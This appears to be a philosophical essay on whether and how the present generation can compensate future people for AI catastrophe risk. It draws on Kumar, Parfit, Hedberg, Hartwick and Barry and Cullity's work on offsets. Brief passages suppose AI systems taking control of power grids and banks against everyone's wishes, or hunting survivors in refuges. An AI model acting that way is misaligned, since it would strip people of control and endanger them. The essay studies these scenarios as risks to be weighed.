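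The threshold account also misses some harms. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible clearly harms him, but doesn't push him below any plausible threshold. One solution is to say that an act harms someone if it either pushes them below the threshold or makes them worse off than they would have been without it. This gives a strange result for AI. Suppose a girl is conceived a month before the launch of an AI system and her brother two years after it, and the system later causes a disaster that leaves them both with £10,000 a year. Without the launch, she would have had £30,000 a year and he would never have existed. If the threshold is £12,000, she can claim £20,000 a year and he can claim £2,000.

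Parfit would probably have objected to this. He compared two medical programmes that would prevent the same handicap in the same number of children. In one, doctors test pregnant women and treat the foetus. In the other, they test women before conception and ask carriers to wait two months and be treated, so that they have different, healthy children. He thought that if there were money for only one programme, it would make no moral difference which was cancelled, even though only cancelling the first would leave any child worse off than they would otherwise have been. By the same reasoning, the brother and sister should have equal claims. The brother's claim would then have to rest on what anyone in his position could expect, because it can't rest on what would have happened to him.

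Whether someone is owed payment for a good life cut short depends on whether the threshold includes a normal length of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version on which creating someone harms him only if his life span and potential for development are drastically reduced. On that version, a person who dies at forty might be owed something even if his life was happy, but money could only improve the years he lives.

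By the earlier formulas, this would achieve little. If the value of a year cannot exceed 7, forty years of unlimited wealth are worth at most 280, the same as about 47 ordinary years. No payment is then enough to reach a threshold of seventy ordinary years, which are worth 420. Without the ceiling, he would need about ninety times ordinary consumption in every year of his life to reach it. For a child who dies at five, unlimited wealth with the ceiling adds less than the value of one ordinary year. This version of the threshold account therefore requires a payment that nobody can make in full.

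### Kumar on unjustifiable risk

Kumar (2018) argues in *Risking Future Generations* that the wrong lies in the conduct of those who impose the risk. He imagines a driver speeding past a parent who is teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver hits nobody, but he has wronged them both by putting them in serious danger without a good reason. If people can be wronged without being harmed, the Risky Policy may have wronged people even if it made nobody worse off.

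Kumar bases his argument on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that people must act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the strongest objection to it with the strongest objection to each alternative. The objections come from standpoints, such as those of a driver and a pedestrian, and rest on what people in that position usually have reason to want, whoever they are. Each objection is discounted by the probability that the bad event will happen.

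Kumar thinks the policy put people in the far future at risk, even though those who died would not have existed without it. He thinks anyone who denies this misunderstands risk. He describes a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a genetic mutation linked to severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Even if tests later showed that this child never carried the mutation, the couple still put their child at risk, given what they knew. We judge a person's risk by what happens to people like him, as when a man estimates his chance of going bald from men of similar age and background. In the same way, the community put whoever would live in the far future at risk, without knowing who they would be.

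Parfit objected to any view on which people whose existence depends on a choice have rights against those who made it. He imagined a child with a life-shortening condition whose mother could have avoided it by waiting and having a different child. He said that if he were the child, he would be glad to exist and would waive any right his mother had violated. Kumar accepts that such people can't wholly regret the decision, but thinks they can still blame those who made it for showing too little concern for whoever would live with the consequences. This seems right. A man whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive and still condemn the people who started the war, just as the passenger in Woodward's example can be glad to be alive and still condemn the airline.

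The weakest part of Kumar's argument is his treatment of existence. He allows that existing may be a benefit but doesn't count it among the interests that belong to a standpoint. If he did, people who owed their lives to the Risky Policy would have a strong reason to accept it. The best reason for leaving it out is that the community has to justify itself to whoever will live. Everyone in that group will exist under either policy, so existence doesn't favor either one. But that reason is less convincing if one policy leads to far more people existing than the other.

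Kumar doesn't discuss bequests, but a bequest can matter on his account if it is part of the principle being tested. People who live in 2090 could easily reject a principle that lets people build dangerous AI and leave nothing. They would find it harder to reject one that requires every feasible precaution and a large bequest, because they would have a benefit to weigh against the danger. They could still reject it if waiting ten years would remove most of the risk and people today would lose only some growth. In the Risky Policy, the community gains only a slightly higher living standard for a century, and Kumar thinks this can't justify the danger. AI is a harder case because it might cure diseases in the same people it endangers.

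A bequest can be part of what people owe for imposing an unjustifiable risk, but it doesn't remove the wrong. Everyone exposed to such a risk has a complaint, even if no disaster happens. That includes a woman who dies in a disaster at forty after a happy life, and she doesn't have to show that she would otherwise have lived longer. Kumar says that harm may affect the redress owed but gives no way to calculate the amount. Money given to her during her life could at most acknowledge the wrong.

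### Prospects before anyone is conceived

Developers could say that everyone stood to gain on average, because the chance of a much better life outweighed the chance of a disaster. This makes sense for an adult who is alive when the developers decide. She exists at the start of all hundred futures, of which 90 are prosperous, 6 include a survivable disaster and 4 end in extinction, and she can ask whether she would take that gamble.

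Someone born in 2090 is not in that position. Once the hundred futures diverge, different couples meet and conceive at different times, so by 2090 the futures would contain almost entirely different people. The survivors of a disaster never had a 90% chance of prosperity, because in most of the good futures they wouldn't exist. A person does have prospects from conception onwards, but by then others have already decided to develop AI.

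The best defence of the developers uses Kumar's account of risk. An architect who designs a maternity ward doesn't know which babies will be born there, and most of their parents may not have met. He can still say later that, on the evidence he had, his design gave babies born there the best chance of surviving. It would be silly to reply that they had no prospects when he drew the plans. Even for people who are already alive, we estimate risk from a general description, such as a driver on a certain road. A description of that kind should also be enough for people who will live in 2090.

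This defence is sound, but it leaves out extinction. If extinction comes before 2090, 4 of the hundred futures have no one in them that year. If the other 96 have equal populations, people alive in 2090 have about a 94% chance of prosperity and a 6% chance of living after a disaster. These figures exclude the 4% risk of extinction because extinction would leave no one to have a complaint.

The calculation is also distorted if a survivable disaster reduces the population. If it halves the number of people alive in 2090, only about 3% of the people alive that year across the hundred futures would be living after a disaster, instead of 6%. A deadlier disaster therefore makes the prospects of people in 2090 look better. To avoid this, the developers would also have to justify the risk to people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck. Even then, good average prospects would only help to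 justify the decision, and survivors would still need something to live on.

### People who never exist

No bequest can reach people who are never born, so the question is whether extinction wrongs them. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, which concern existing people. On this view, an AI catastrophe would be terribly wrong because it would kill and terrify people, but there might be little or nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely and contentedly decided not to have children.

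Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, also denies that possible people have a claim to exist, but he thinks there is another reason to preserve humanity. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. People commonly think this way about species and great works of art, whose destruction can be a loss even if nobody owned them.

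Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge Finneron-Burns and Frick's shared assumption that not existing can't harm merely possible people. A good argument for the assumption is that if possible people had a claim to exist, nearly every choice would defeat countless claims. Whether or not we build AI, for example, we exclude the people who would have existed had we chosen otherwise. A defender of such claims could answer that ordinary choices leave out some possible people and let others live, while extinction leaves out all of them. That difference is real, but it seems easier to explain as the end of something valuable than as a wrong to trillions of people who never live.

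If extinction wrongs people who never exist, no payment can reach them, and if it doesn't, they are owed none. A fund therefore can't reduce its obligations to the people who would die by claiming to have done something for those who would never be born. Kumar adds that choosing the Risky Policy was wrong even if nobody comes to live in the further future, although in that case it wronged no one in that future.

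### A loss without a victim

Many people would still say that losing the whole future is a disaster beyond the deaths involved. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, others will outlive them. Some philosophers explain this by the number of good lives that extinction would prevent, while others, like Frick, appeal to the value of humanity itself. Both explanations can be impersonal, meaning that they can count an outcome as worse even if it is not worse for anyone.

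In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit asks whether it would be in itself better if more people existed with lives worth living. On a narrow view, it wouldn't, because never existing would not have been worse for these people. He notes that some people find this view plausible, some believe the opposite and some are undecided. For those who reject the narrow view, the loss of the future can be enormous even though it has no victim.

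Compensation makes up a particular person's loss, so other benefits can't compensate for an impersonal loss, though they might outweigh it. Suppose a government floods an uninhabited valley to supply water to a city, destroying a unique painted cave. If the water is worth more than the cave, the loss is justified, but if nobody owned or visited the cave, there is nobody to compensate.

The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose it adds 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction and removes 6 points of risk from other dangers, such as pandemics. Using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 possible future people, the net 2-point reduction is worth an expected 200 trillion lives. For someone who counts possible lives, this would be a very strong reason to build the AI, although the people who gained a life would be different from those who lost one, and nobody would have received compensation. On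 Frick's view, humanity is valuable in itself, so making people richer for a few decades doesn't obviously make up for having no people afterwards.

It also isn't clear what would have to survive. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick leaves the meaning of humanity's survival open, and that people often use the word "humanity" as if it named something separate from the human beings who make it up. If the valuable thing included human art and science, an archive on the Moon could preserve some of what people value, but it wouldn't be a bequest unless somebody was there to receive it.

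An impersonal loss is easily outweighed as a reason for caution because, as Kumar notes, duties owed to particular people usually take priority over other reasons. If we owe duties to living people but our duties to the future are impersonal, a government can more easily decide that protecting today's jobs matters more than reducing a danger to later generations. This is why Kumar wants to show that the Risky Policy wrongs people.

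Extinction also affects people alive now, even if it comes long after their deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects make sense only if others will live after us. A researcher seeking a cure that might take a century to find would have less reason to continue if she knew that nobody would be alive to use it. She is a victim in the ordinary sense, since she exists and can object. But money wouldn't help her much, because her work depends on people existing later.

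## Capital, knowledge and institutions as payment

A generation that builds dangerous AI can leave things to the people who live after it, but not to people who never exist. Climate change raised the question of compensation earlier, since many of its victims will be born after the people who burned the fuel have died. Hedberg (2013), in *Wouldn't Future People Like to Know?*, asked what could compensate those victims. His main answer was knowledge, but he set three conditions that apply equally to money, machines and institutions.

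### Fred's two debts

Hedberg requires that future people find the thing valuable, that the givers have good reason to expect it to last, and that the givers not already owe it to future people on other grounds.

He explains the condition about existing debts with an example. Fred borrows $100 from Betty, then scrapes her car, which will cost $100 to repair. If he gives her $100 and says it settles both the loan and the car, Betty should object, because he owes her $200.

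This condition excludes much of what a generation might count as compensation. Hedberg thinks children have a right to free elementary education, so the schools that provide it, like the loan, can't count. A generation also can't count the harm it refrains from doing, just as Fred wouldn't compensate Betty by not driving into her house later that day. An AI company that cancels its most dangerous system does not thereby compensate future people for the risk from the systems it does release.

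The original debt is hard to quantify. The political philosopher John Rawls held that each generation must save enough to keep just institutions going, but, as Hedberg notes, he didn't think anyone could yet say precisely how much. Without a figure, a government that leaves £100 billion worth of railways can't tell how much of that is compensation. A rough test is to count only what it leaves beyond what it would have left without taking the risk, though this overstates the compensation from a generation that had planned to leave too little.

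A single payment can settle debts to two people. Suppose Fred also promised his dying wife, Wilma, that he would help Betty keep the car in good condition. Paying for the repair keeps that promise and compensates Betty. Similarly, a foundation that promised a donor, now dead, that it would preserve a library could still offer the library to future people as compensation.

Hedberg imagines that Fred offers Betty a gift card for an online shop where she has no account. The card might buy her more than cash would, but if she insists on cash, he should pay cash. Future people can't make such demands, so Hedberg prefers compensation with obvious practical uses, which few people are likely to refuse.

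### Hartwick's rule

Economists have a rule for leaving machines to later generations in place of the minerals that earlier ones use up. *Rawlsian Investment Rules for "Intergenerational Equity"* quotes Hartwick's instruction to "Invest all profits or rents from exhaustible resources in reproducible capital such as machines". The rent is what the resource earns above the cost of extracting it, so a country whose oil sells for £10 billion and costs £4 billion to pump would put £6 billion into new capital. Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, described an economy that makes its goods from machines, labour and an exhaustible mineral. Consumption per person stays constant if that economy is efficient and invests all its current rents from the mineral. Hartwick (1978), in *Investing returns from depleting renewable resource stocks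 and intergenerational equity*, extended the rule to renewable resources.

The rule works only if machines are very good substitutes for the mineral. Suppose that yearly output, in suitable units, is

Y = K^0.8 × E^0.2,

where K is the stock of machines and E is the amount of the mineral used that year. The exponent 0.2 means that the mineral's rent is a fifth of output, so people invest a fifth and consume the rest. If the machines are worth three years' output at the start, the stock doubles in fifteen years. The same output then needs only a sixteenth as much of the mineral. Use falls so fast that a deposit equal to five years' use at the starting rate lasts for ever. If the exponents were the other way round, no amount of investment could keep consumption constant.

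Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Hartwick Rule*, explain why following the rule keeps consumption constant. Under certain conditions, the value of what people add to all their stocks of capital, minus the value of what they use up, equals the present value of all later changes in well-being. If that difference is always zero, well-being never changes. The result requires a constant population, market prices for every kind of capital, and a technology that improves only when people invest in knowledge. A generation that follows the rule for a while may still be consuming more than later generations could sustain.

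Hartwick's rule helps little in setting a payment for AI risk. His model economy has no catastrophes, and nobody sells protection from extinction, so an AI company has no market price to calculate a rent from. Investment made under the rule is also payment for the oil. In Hedberg's terms, a country that invests its oil revenue in railways has repaid the loan but still owes something for the car.

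Money is simpler, and Hedberg thinks it meets his conditions for the near future. Over centuries it is less reliable, since many old currencies no longer buy anything. Money is also little use in a famine if there isn't enough food to buy, so he would give the victims food and help them grow more. This problem is much worse in a global disaster, where there may be no unharmed country to import from.

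### Fish, saws and a borrowed house

Hartwick's rule is part of a wider view that a generation may use things up if it leaves equally useful things behind. Robert Solow defended this view in *Sustainability*, arguing that people who don't eat one species of fish can eat another, so "we do not owe to the future any particular thing".

Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, had argued against treating everything as replaceable in this way. He imagines that you stay in a friend's house for a month while he is away. Before you leave, you restock the fridge, do the laundry and mow the lawn. You could instead leave enough money to cover all this, and your friend might prefer that, since he could spend it on something else. But Page thinks you ought to put the house back as you found it, because it isn't yours to run down. Anything extra, such as flowers, would be a gift. He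 thinks a generation is in the same position towards natural resources and the culture it inherited, because it did nothing to create them.

Solow's view seems better for minor things, because few people would mind if a guest replaced the rice with pasta. Page answers that some things are essential, and people will trade only a little of them. Someone imprisoned by mistake for a day may be able to name a sum that would make up for it, but after twenty years he may have no idea how to begin. Page adds that Germany and Japan quickly rebuilt the factories and other capital they lost in the war, but couldn't have managed without energy and metals.

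Asheim and Buchholz repeat the economist Richard Norgaard's example of a society that lives off a forest. Its descendants may gain more if people let the trees grow than if they leave more saws. Howarth writes in a 2011 handbook chapter on intergenerational justice that some environmental writers want to protect "critical natural capital", the parts of nature that people may be unable to replace. This would still leave people free to exchange less important things.

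Whether extra capital could compensate people for an AI disaster depends on what they would lose. If the disaster wrecked power stations and factories, survivors with tools and materials could rebuild them, and extra capital would be a reasonable payment. If it left AI systems in charge of power grids and banks against everybody's wishes, extra capital wouldn't give control back to people, and the systems could use it too.

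Even when money can replace a loss, somebody has to set it aside in time. Page gives an example in which a government has $100,000 to spend on safety. It could improve a nuclear plant and save four lives in thirty years' time. Or it could spend half the money on saving one life now and invest the rest at 7%, which would grow to about $381,000 by then, enough to save more than seven lives. Both generations do better under the second plan, but only if the government actually invests the other $50,000. If it spends that money on something else, the later generation loses the four lives and gets nothing. Page says that defending this choice because the government could have invested the money is like saying that I may harm you because I could have helped you, even though I didn't.

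He adds that such investments can't grow at high rates forever. At 10% a year, $5 billion becomes about $69 trillion in a century, while an economy growing at 3% becomes only nineteen times larger. A fund that kept growing at 10% would eventually be bigger than the whole economy.

### Whether AI's own benefits can pay for its risk

An AI developer might say that AI itself is the bequest, because it will make future people rich and cure their diseases. The hundred futures give a rough test of this. Suppose people become ten times as rich as today in the 90 good futures, lose half their consumption in the 6 survivable disasters, and die in the other 4. With the ceiling formula for the value of a life, u = 7 − 1/c, the average is

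0.90 × 6.9 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 0 = 6.51.

Life at today's standard is worth 6, so the gamble looks good for someone who would otherwise have stayed at that standard. But if consumption would have grown by 2% a year for sixty years, life without AI would be worth about 6.70, and the gamble looks bad. It still looks bad if AI makes people ten times richer than they would otherwise have been in sixty years and a disaster halves that level, because its average value is then 6.66. Wealth from AI is therefore much better compensation for people who would have been poor without it.

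Even a favourable average doesn't help the victims, because nothing can be moved to them from the 90 good futures. It is as if the firm with the tank of explosives promised to pay the villagers only if the tank didn't explode. That promise might make the risk worth taking for them beforehand, but it wouldn't compensate them for an explosion.

Hedberg discusses a similar argument about the climate, that emissions are permissible because the benefits people leave to later generations outweigh the damage. He doubts that they do, but he also thinks the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they did. Some individuals would still lose their homes or their lives, and gains to other people don't compensate them. We also can't assume that the victims would have agreed, just as the rich man couldn't assume the consent of the islander whose arm his gold cube broke.

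It is also unclear how much of the gain is a gift, since most future people will presumably pay for what AI companies sell them. A patient who pays the full price for a cure gains from the deal, but she would not think the company had also compensated her for endangering her life.

Cures are still the strongest case for counting AI's benefits, because they could save the very people whom AI endangers. Page warns against relying on them too early. It is much easier to foresee that containing radioactive waste will prevent cancers than that doctors will learn to cure them, and many millions of people with little or no medical care wouldn't get a cure if one arrived. An AI developer who skips a precaution because they expect AI to cure cancer soon is relying on the same kind of guess.

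### "Hedging the Singularity" and unequal growth

The calculation above assumes that everybody shares in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) considers an economy in which most people don't benefit from a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold but the typical household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, which halves the household's consumption.

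Suppose total consumption is 100 before the jump and households have 70 of it. Afterwards the total is 1,000, of which households have 35 and the owners of AI have 965. A 30% tax on the owners' consumption raises about 290. Even if the government wastes 27% of this, about 211 reaches the households. They then have 246, or 3.5 times what they started with. The same policy achieves much less when growth is small. If total consumption rises by only half and the households' share halves, the same tax and waste leave them about 5% better off than before the jump.

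Transfers are an attractive way to share the gains because the money comes out of the growth itself, so nobody has to save it beforehand. Chen suggests that governments could design transfers in advance that would start if a singularity occurred. Private insurance would be harder. Households can buy shares in listed AI companies, but much of the capital that would displace them belongs to founders or to firms that don't exist yet. People who haven't been born yet can't buy shares at all.

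Chen outlined the theory, and AI agents wrote everything after the preface. He admits that one result is wrong as written, namely that people who can't insure themselves may rationally block AI even if the winners could compensate the losers. He says this is true only if the calculation leaves out extinction risk. The arithmetic of the transfers is easy to check and doesn't depend on that result, but the tenfold jump is an assumption.

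Transfers also provide no compensation in the ten bad futures. In Chen's model, all assets pay nothing after extinction, so the risk of extinction lowers their price today. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, the price of AI shares is 26.5 times their yearly dividend when extinction is impossible and 20.5 times when a fifth of singularities kill everyone. In a survivable disaster, there may be little growth to tax or no government to tax it.

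### What knowledge can pay for

One advantage of knowledge over money is that giving it to one person leaves just as much for everyone else. Hedberg thinks this makes it suitable for compensating future people as a group, since nobody will be able to identify every victim of climate change. He compares it to clean water, which every society needs. People have also passed knowledge on for thousands of years, so it meets his condition that compensation must last.

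The harder question is whether people already owe this inheritance to their successors. One argument that they do is that they should pass on benefits like those they received from earlier generations. Hedberg replies that any such debt is to the dead, and that the dead mostly worked for their own benefit and left burdens as well. The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that heirs who let an inherited castle fall down take unfair advantage of the people who built it. Hedberg answers that this would at most require the heirs to maintain the castle, not to add new towers.

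We may therefore already owe future people the knowledge we have, in which case only new knowledge can compensate them. This is a problem for one of Hedberg's own proposals, to store existing knowledge in secure underground archives. If people already have a duty to preserve what they know, an archive seems only to fulfil it. The best defence of the proposal is that ordinary libraries are enough to meet the duty, and an archive that can survive a nuclear war goes well beyond it.

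Hedberg would spend most of the money on more direct help, such as research on heat-tolerant crops, which might get people through a drought when a biography or a recipe wouldn't. He thinks no amount of knowledge cancels the harm, and describes compensation as a partial atonement. This seems right for AI too, since a medical library would greatly help someone who survived a disaster but wouldn't bring back her family.

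The most valuable new knowledge might be research that makes AI systems safer, but such research lowers the risk rather than compensating future people for it. Knowledge for survivors would have to be more basic, such as how to purify water or restart a power station without working computers. An archive for survivors could also be dangerous if it explained how to build the system that caused the disaster.

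### Institutions need people to run them

Institutions such as courts, parliaments and public health services would be valuable to almost anyone. Hedberg thinks people can pass them on, though some need reform first. Page suggests that common law may be an institution through which one generation can, in a sense, communicate with another. Judges today still apply centuries-old principles, and litigants benefit without knowing who worked them out.

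Institutions can't be stored for later use. A court exists only while judges turn up and others obey them, so an institution may well fail in the disaster it was designed for. Many institutions also wouldn't count as compensation if Rawls is right that each generation must keep just institutions going, because we would already owe them to future people.

New arrangements for emergencies are better candidates for compensation. A country could agree beforehand who would ration food if the payment system stopped working, and train people in every town to do it. This would cost little and would make other bequests more useful, since a warehouse of grain does less good if an armed group seizes it. People would need to practice the plan regularly so that they didn't forget it.

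### What a bequest is worth in each future

A bequest does more good when its recipients are poorer. In the ceiling formula, one more unit of consumption is worth 1/c², where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The unit is worth 1/10² = 0.01 if people consume ten times as much as today, 1/0.5² = 4 if their consumption has halved, and 0 if humanity is extinct.

A unit is worth more in a disaster because it helps poor people more than rich people. If the same unit is available in all 100 futures, its total worth is 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 in the good futures and 6 × 4 = 24 in the disasters. So about 96% of its expected worth lies in the 6 survivable disasters, provided it outlasts them.

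Ordinary capital does badly by this standard. Suppose company shares grow tenfold in the good futures and become worthless in a disaster. One unit invested in them has an expected worth of 0.90 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09. Suppose a stockpile of food doesn't grow, is useless in the good futures and survives every disaster. One unit spent on it has an expected worth of 0.06 × 4 = 0.24. The stockpile is the better bequest even if it has only a 40% chance of surviving a disaster.

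This depends on the ceiling formula's risk aversion of 2. The table also gives results for 1, where there is no ceiling, and for 4, the value Chen uses.

| Risk aversion | Share of a lasting bequest's worth that lies in disasters | Expected worth of the shares | Expected worth of the food store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.0009 | 0.96 |

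With a risk aversion of 1, the shares are the better bequest, because even very rich people benefit a fair amount from more money. Most estimates are above 1, which favours the food store.

The figures also depend on the assumption that everybody is rich in the good futures. If most households have half their earlier consumption, as in Chen's extreme case without transfers, a unit is worth 4 to them in the good futures too, and ordinary savings would be an excellent bequest. With the 30% tax, they have 3.5 times their earlier consumption and a unit is worth only about 0.08 to them. So a government that credibly promised to share the gains could put more of its bequest into preparing for disasters.

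Shares and grain would help the people who die in the 4 extinctions only if they could use them first. A bequest that improves a child's life while living standards are still about what they are today is worth 1 per unit to her, whichever future follows. That is more than the store's expected worth of 0.24, but it helps different people, since a playground, for example, doesn't feed anyone born after a disaster. A generation that wanted to leave something to everyone it endangered would have to make such early bequests and also store grain.

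### Food reserves, archives and refuges

Food stocks are the simplest bequest for survivors. A person needs roughly 2,100 calories a day, which is about 0.6 kilograms of dry grain, or 220 kilograms a year. A year's supply for a million people would weigh about 220,000 tonnes. Grain doesn't keep for ever, so someone has to sell the old stock and replace it regularly. The store also has to be close enough for people to reach without fuel. These problems are familiar to large grain merchants, so food reserves look like the safest choice for the first year or two after a disaster, after which people have to grow their own food.

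Some practical evidence suggests that stored seeds can help people recover from a disaster. In 2015, scientists who had lost the use of their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew duplicates from the vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. They grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seed back to the vault. This shows that a remote store can work, but the scientists had trained staff, safe fields and aircraft to carry the boxes, and survivors of a global disaster might have none of these.

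Hedberg would put the archives underground, with copies in several places so that losing one wouldn't matter much. He doesn't trust digital storage alone, because future people may lose the means to read it. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, began collecting physical books and films because of the same concern. The quick recovery of Germany and Japan after the Second World War gives some hope that survivors could use an archive, but it is only partly relevant. Both countries still had engineers who knew how to run a steelworks, and other countries would trade with them. Nobody has yet rebuilt an industrial economy from manuals, which are a poor substitute for experienced engineers.

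The evidence on refuges is less encouraging. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a large glass enclosure in Arizona with its own farm. They lost a lot of weight, and oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. Most refuges wouldn't need to be sealed, so this was an unusually hard test. But the managers could send in oxygen because the outside world was working normally, which people in a refuge couldn't count on.

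An AI disaster may also differ from the disasters people usually build refuges for. If AI systems caused a collapse of power and trade and stopped working themselves, a remote valley with seeds and tools would be as useful as after a volcanic eruption. If they kept operating and tried to find survivors, a refuge might not protect anyone for long. The expected worth of 0.24 for a food store assumes that it survives every disaster, and for hostile AI the chance might be much lower than 40%.

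If a scheme runs for generations, the people it is meant to compensate also have to maintain it. Hedberg calls this the double-burden problem. People born after a disaster would have to rebuild their own lives while guarding the archives and refilling the grain stores for those after them, though they did nothing to create the danger. Seeds and printed books impose less of this burden than refuges with complicated machinery, because they need less attention.

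## Safety research as an offset to the risk

Research that makes AI systems safer makes a disaster less likely, so it can help people who would otherwise have died, whereas stored food helps only survivors. It could therefore help future people who would otherwise die in an extinction, when no payment would reach them.

The hundred futures give a rough estimate of the benefit of safety research. Under the ceiling formula, the average value of a life across them was 6.51. If research turns one of the 4 extinctions into a good future, the average rises by about 0.07, compared with only 0.02 from raising survivors' consumption by a fifth in all 6 disasters. But the research does nothing for people in the 3 remaining extinctions.

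Nozick's remarks about the noisy airport allow for this kind of payment, because he accepted that compensation could include devices that lessen the pollution, such as soundproofing for the neighbours' houses. Soundproofing reduces the airport's own noise for the people who hear it. An AI company that pays for safety research may likewise be reducing the risk it creates for the people who bear it, or it may be like the firm that kept its tank of explosives and made a road junction safer in another town. Philosophers have developed this distinction mostly in arguments about carbon offsets.

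### Toxin in a river

Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when a person may impose an otherwise excessive risk because he also lowers the risk by the same amount. In their main example, people take motor boats out on a river, and each trip releases enough toxin to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. One boater runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as his boat releases. The town is in no more danger than if he had stayed at home, so Barry and Cullity think the risk gives the town no reason to object.

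Now suppose the town had already paid him to remove that amount of toxin. If he does the work and then goes boating, the town's risk is again the same as if he had done neither. But he already owed the town that work, so it can't also make up for the trip. Similarly, if a government pays an AI company to build a tool for monitoring dangerous systems, the company can't count that tool as an offset to the danger from its next product.

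In the most disputed case, nobody extracts toxin from the river. The boater pays his neighbour Ned, who is about to go out on the river, to stay at home, and then goes out himself. The river ends up with the same amount of toxin as if the boater had done nothing, yet Barry and Cullity think he acts wrongly.

Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, explains how the theory reaches these verdicts. The boater must not leave the town at higher risk than it would face if he did nothing, if he did only what he already owed, or if neither he nor Ned went boating. The boater who pays Ned off meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because his own toxin is in the river.

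Barry and Cullity call removing the toxin "sequestering" and stopping someone else from releasing it "forestalling". Planting trees to absorb carbon is sequestering, and giving people cleaner cooking stoves so that they burn less fuel is forestalling. On their view, sequestering can often make a risky act permissible, but forestalling usually can't.

### Whether the same people are safer

An offset can shift risk from one person to another without changing the total. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, describe Greg, a boater who pollutes one river and extracts pollution from another. He makes one town safer and the other more dangerous, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the town he endangered.

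Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, thinks that nearly everyone who offsets carbon is in Greg's position. The weather is so sensitive that a Sunday drive may cause a storm, while the trees planted to offset the drive may prevent a different storm elsewhere. Preventing the second storm does nothing for the people hit by the first. If the driver owed each of them a duty not to harm them, he hasn't met it by protecting others.

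Barry and Cullity reply with a lottery. A hundred people each have a numbered ball in a bag, and someone will draw one ball to decide who suffers a harm. Just before the draw, you shake the bag. There is a 99% chance that you have changed who will be harmed, but everyone's chance is still one in a hundred, so you have not put anyone at greater risk. They think that emitting carbon and removing enough of it at the right time is like shaking the bag. Even pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, so it probably changes who has an accident later. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity defend the example against a later criticism by Stefánsson and a co-author.

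The reply is convincing where the risks are spread over the same people. It also depends on the available evidence, since Barry and Cullity judge an act by the probabilities that this evidence supports. A company's research hasn't lowered anyone's risk, in this sense, until the company has good evidence that the research works.

A person who emits today and plants trees next year has also raised the risk in the meantime, though Barry and Cullity calculate that this makes little difference for carbon. They start from an estimate that a lifetime's emissions shorten other people's lives by six months in total, assuming that carbon stays in the air for a thousand years. Offsetting a year late would then leave a thousandth of the harm, or about four hours of life. They estimate that fifty years of driving in America takes about 80 hours of life from young pedestrians alone.

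The same calculation is much less comforting for AI. Suppose a system adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, and the research that makes it safe arrives after three years. By then people have faced 0.9 of those 3 points, and anyone who died in those three years gets nothing from the research.

Two shorter pieces suggest that offsetting is a compromise even when it works. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that emitting and then offsetting never has the same net result as not emitting, so it is better to avoid the emissions. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* answers the philosopher Luke Elson, who sees no injustice in moving risks around as long as the total risk doesn't rise. It replies that a delay in offsetting can raise the total risk, and that a defensible default could favour not emitting at all.

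### Doing more good elsewhere

Stefánsson argues that if offsetting doesn't compensate the people one has harmed, it is just another way of doing good, and not a very efficient one. He estimates that about $6,000 would offset an average American's lifetime emissions and save at most seven years of life. The same sum given to a malaria charity would save one or two lives, usually those of young children. He concludes that a person who has emitted should give to the malaria charity instead.

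An AI company could use this argument to justify funding vaccines instead of safety research. Barry and Cullity answer that if someone can do something either safely or dangerously, he can't justify the dangerous way by using the savings to help strangers. That seems right, because the people he endangers are entitled to the precaution. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues more modestly that offsetting still meets some of the duties we owe particular people, which gives us a stronger reason to offset than to donate to a more effective charity.

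### The cheap way out

Berkey accepts that the boater shouldn't simply take Ned's place, but he thinks Barry and Cullity draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin and a boat trip adds 100. The boater can remove 100 units for $100 or pay Ned $50 to stay at home. He could also pay Ned and spend the other $50 on removing 50 units.

If the boater only runs the extractor, both men go out and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned and also removes 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. The town would prefer the second plan, which costs the boater no more. This is a strong objection to Barry and Cullity's theory, which permits the first plan and forbids the second.

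Berkey argues that paying Ned off is wrong because the boater profits from Ned's bad intentions. The boater gets his trip for $50, but it would have cost him $100 without Ned's plans. Berkey therefore requires a person to spend at least what it would cost to remove all of the risk he creates, and to use the money in whatever way reduces the total risk most. On this view, nobody may go boating if no extractor exists, because no amount of money would remove the boater's risk.

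This last point is a problem for AI developers, because nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI system reliably safe at any price. If that is equivalent to having no extractor, then on Berkey's view a company can't make its own system permissible by paying a rival to hold back.

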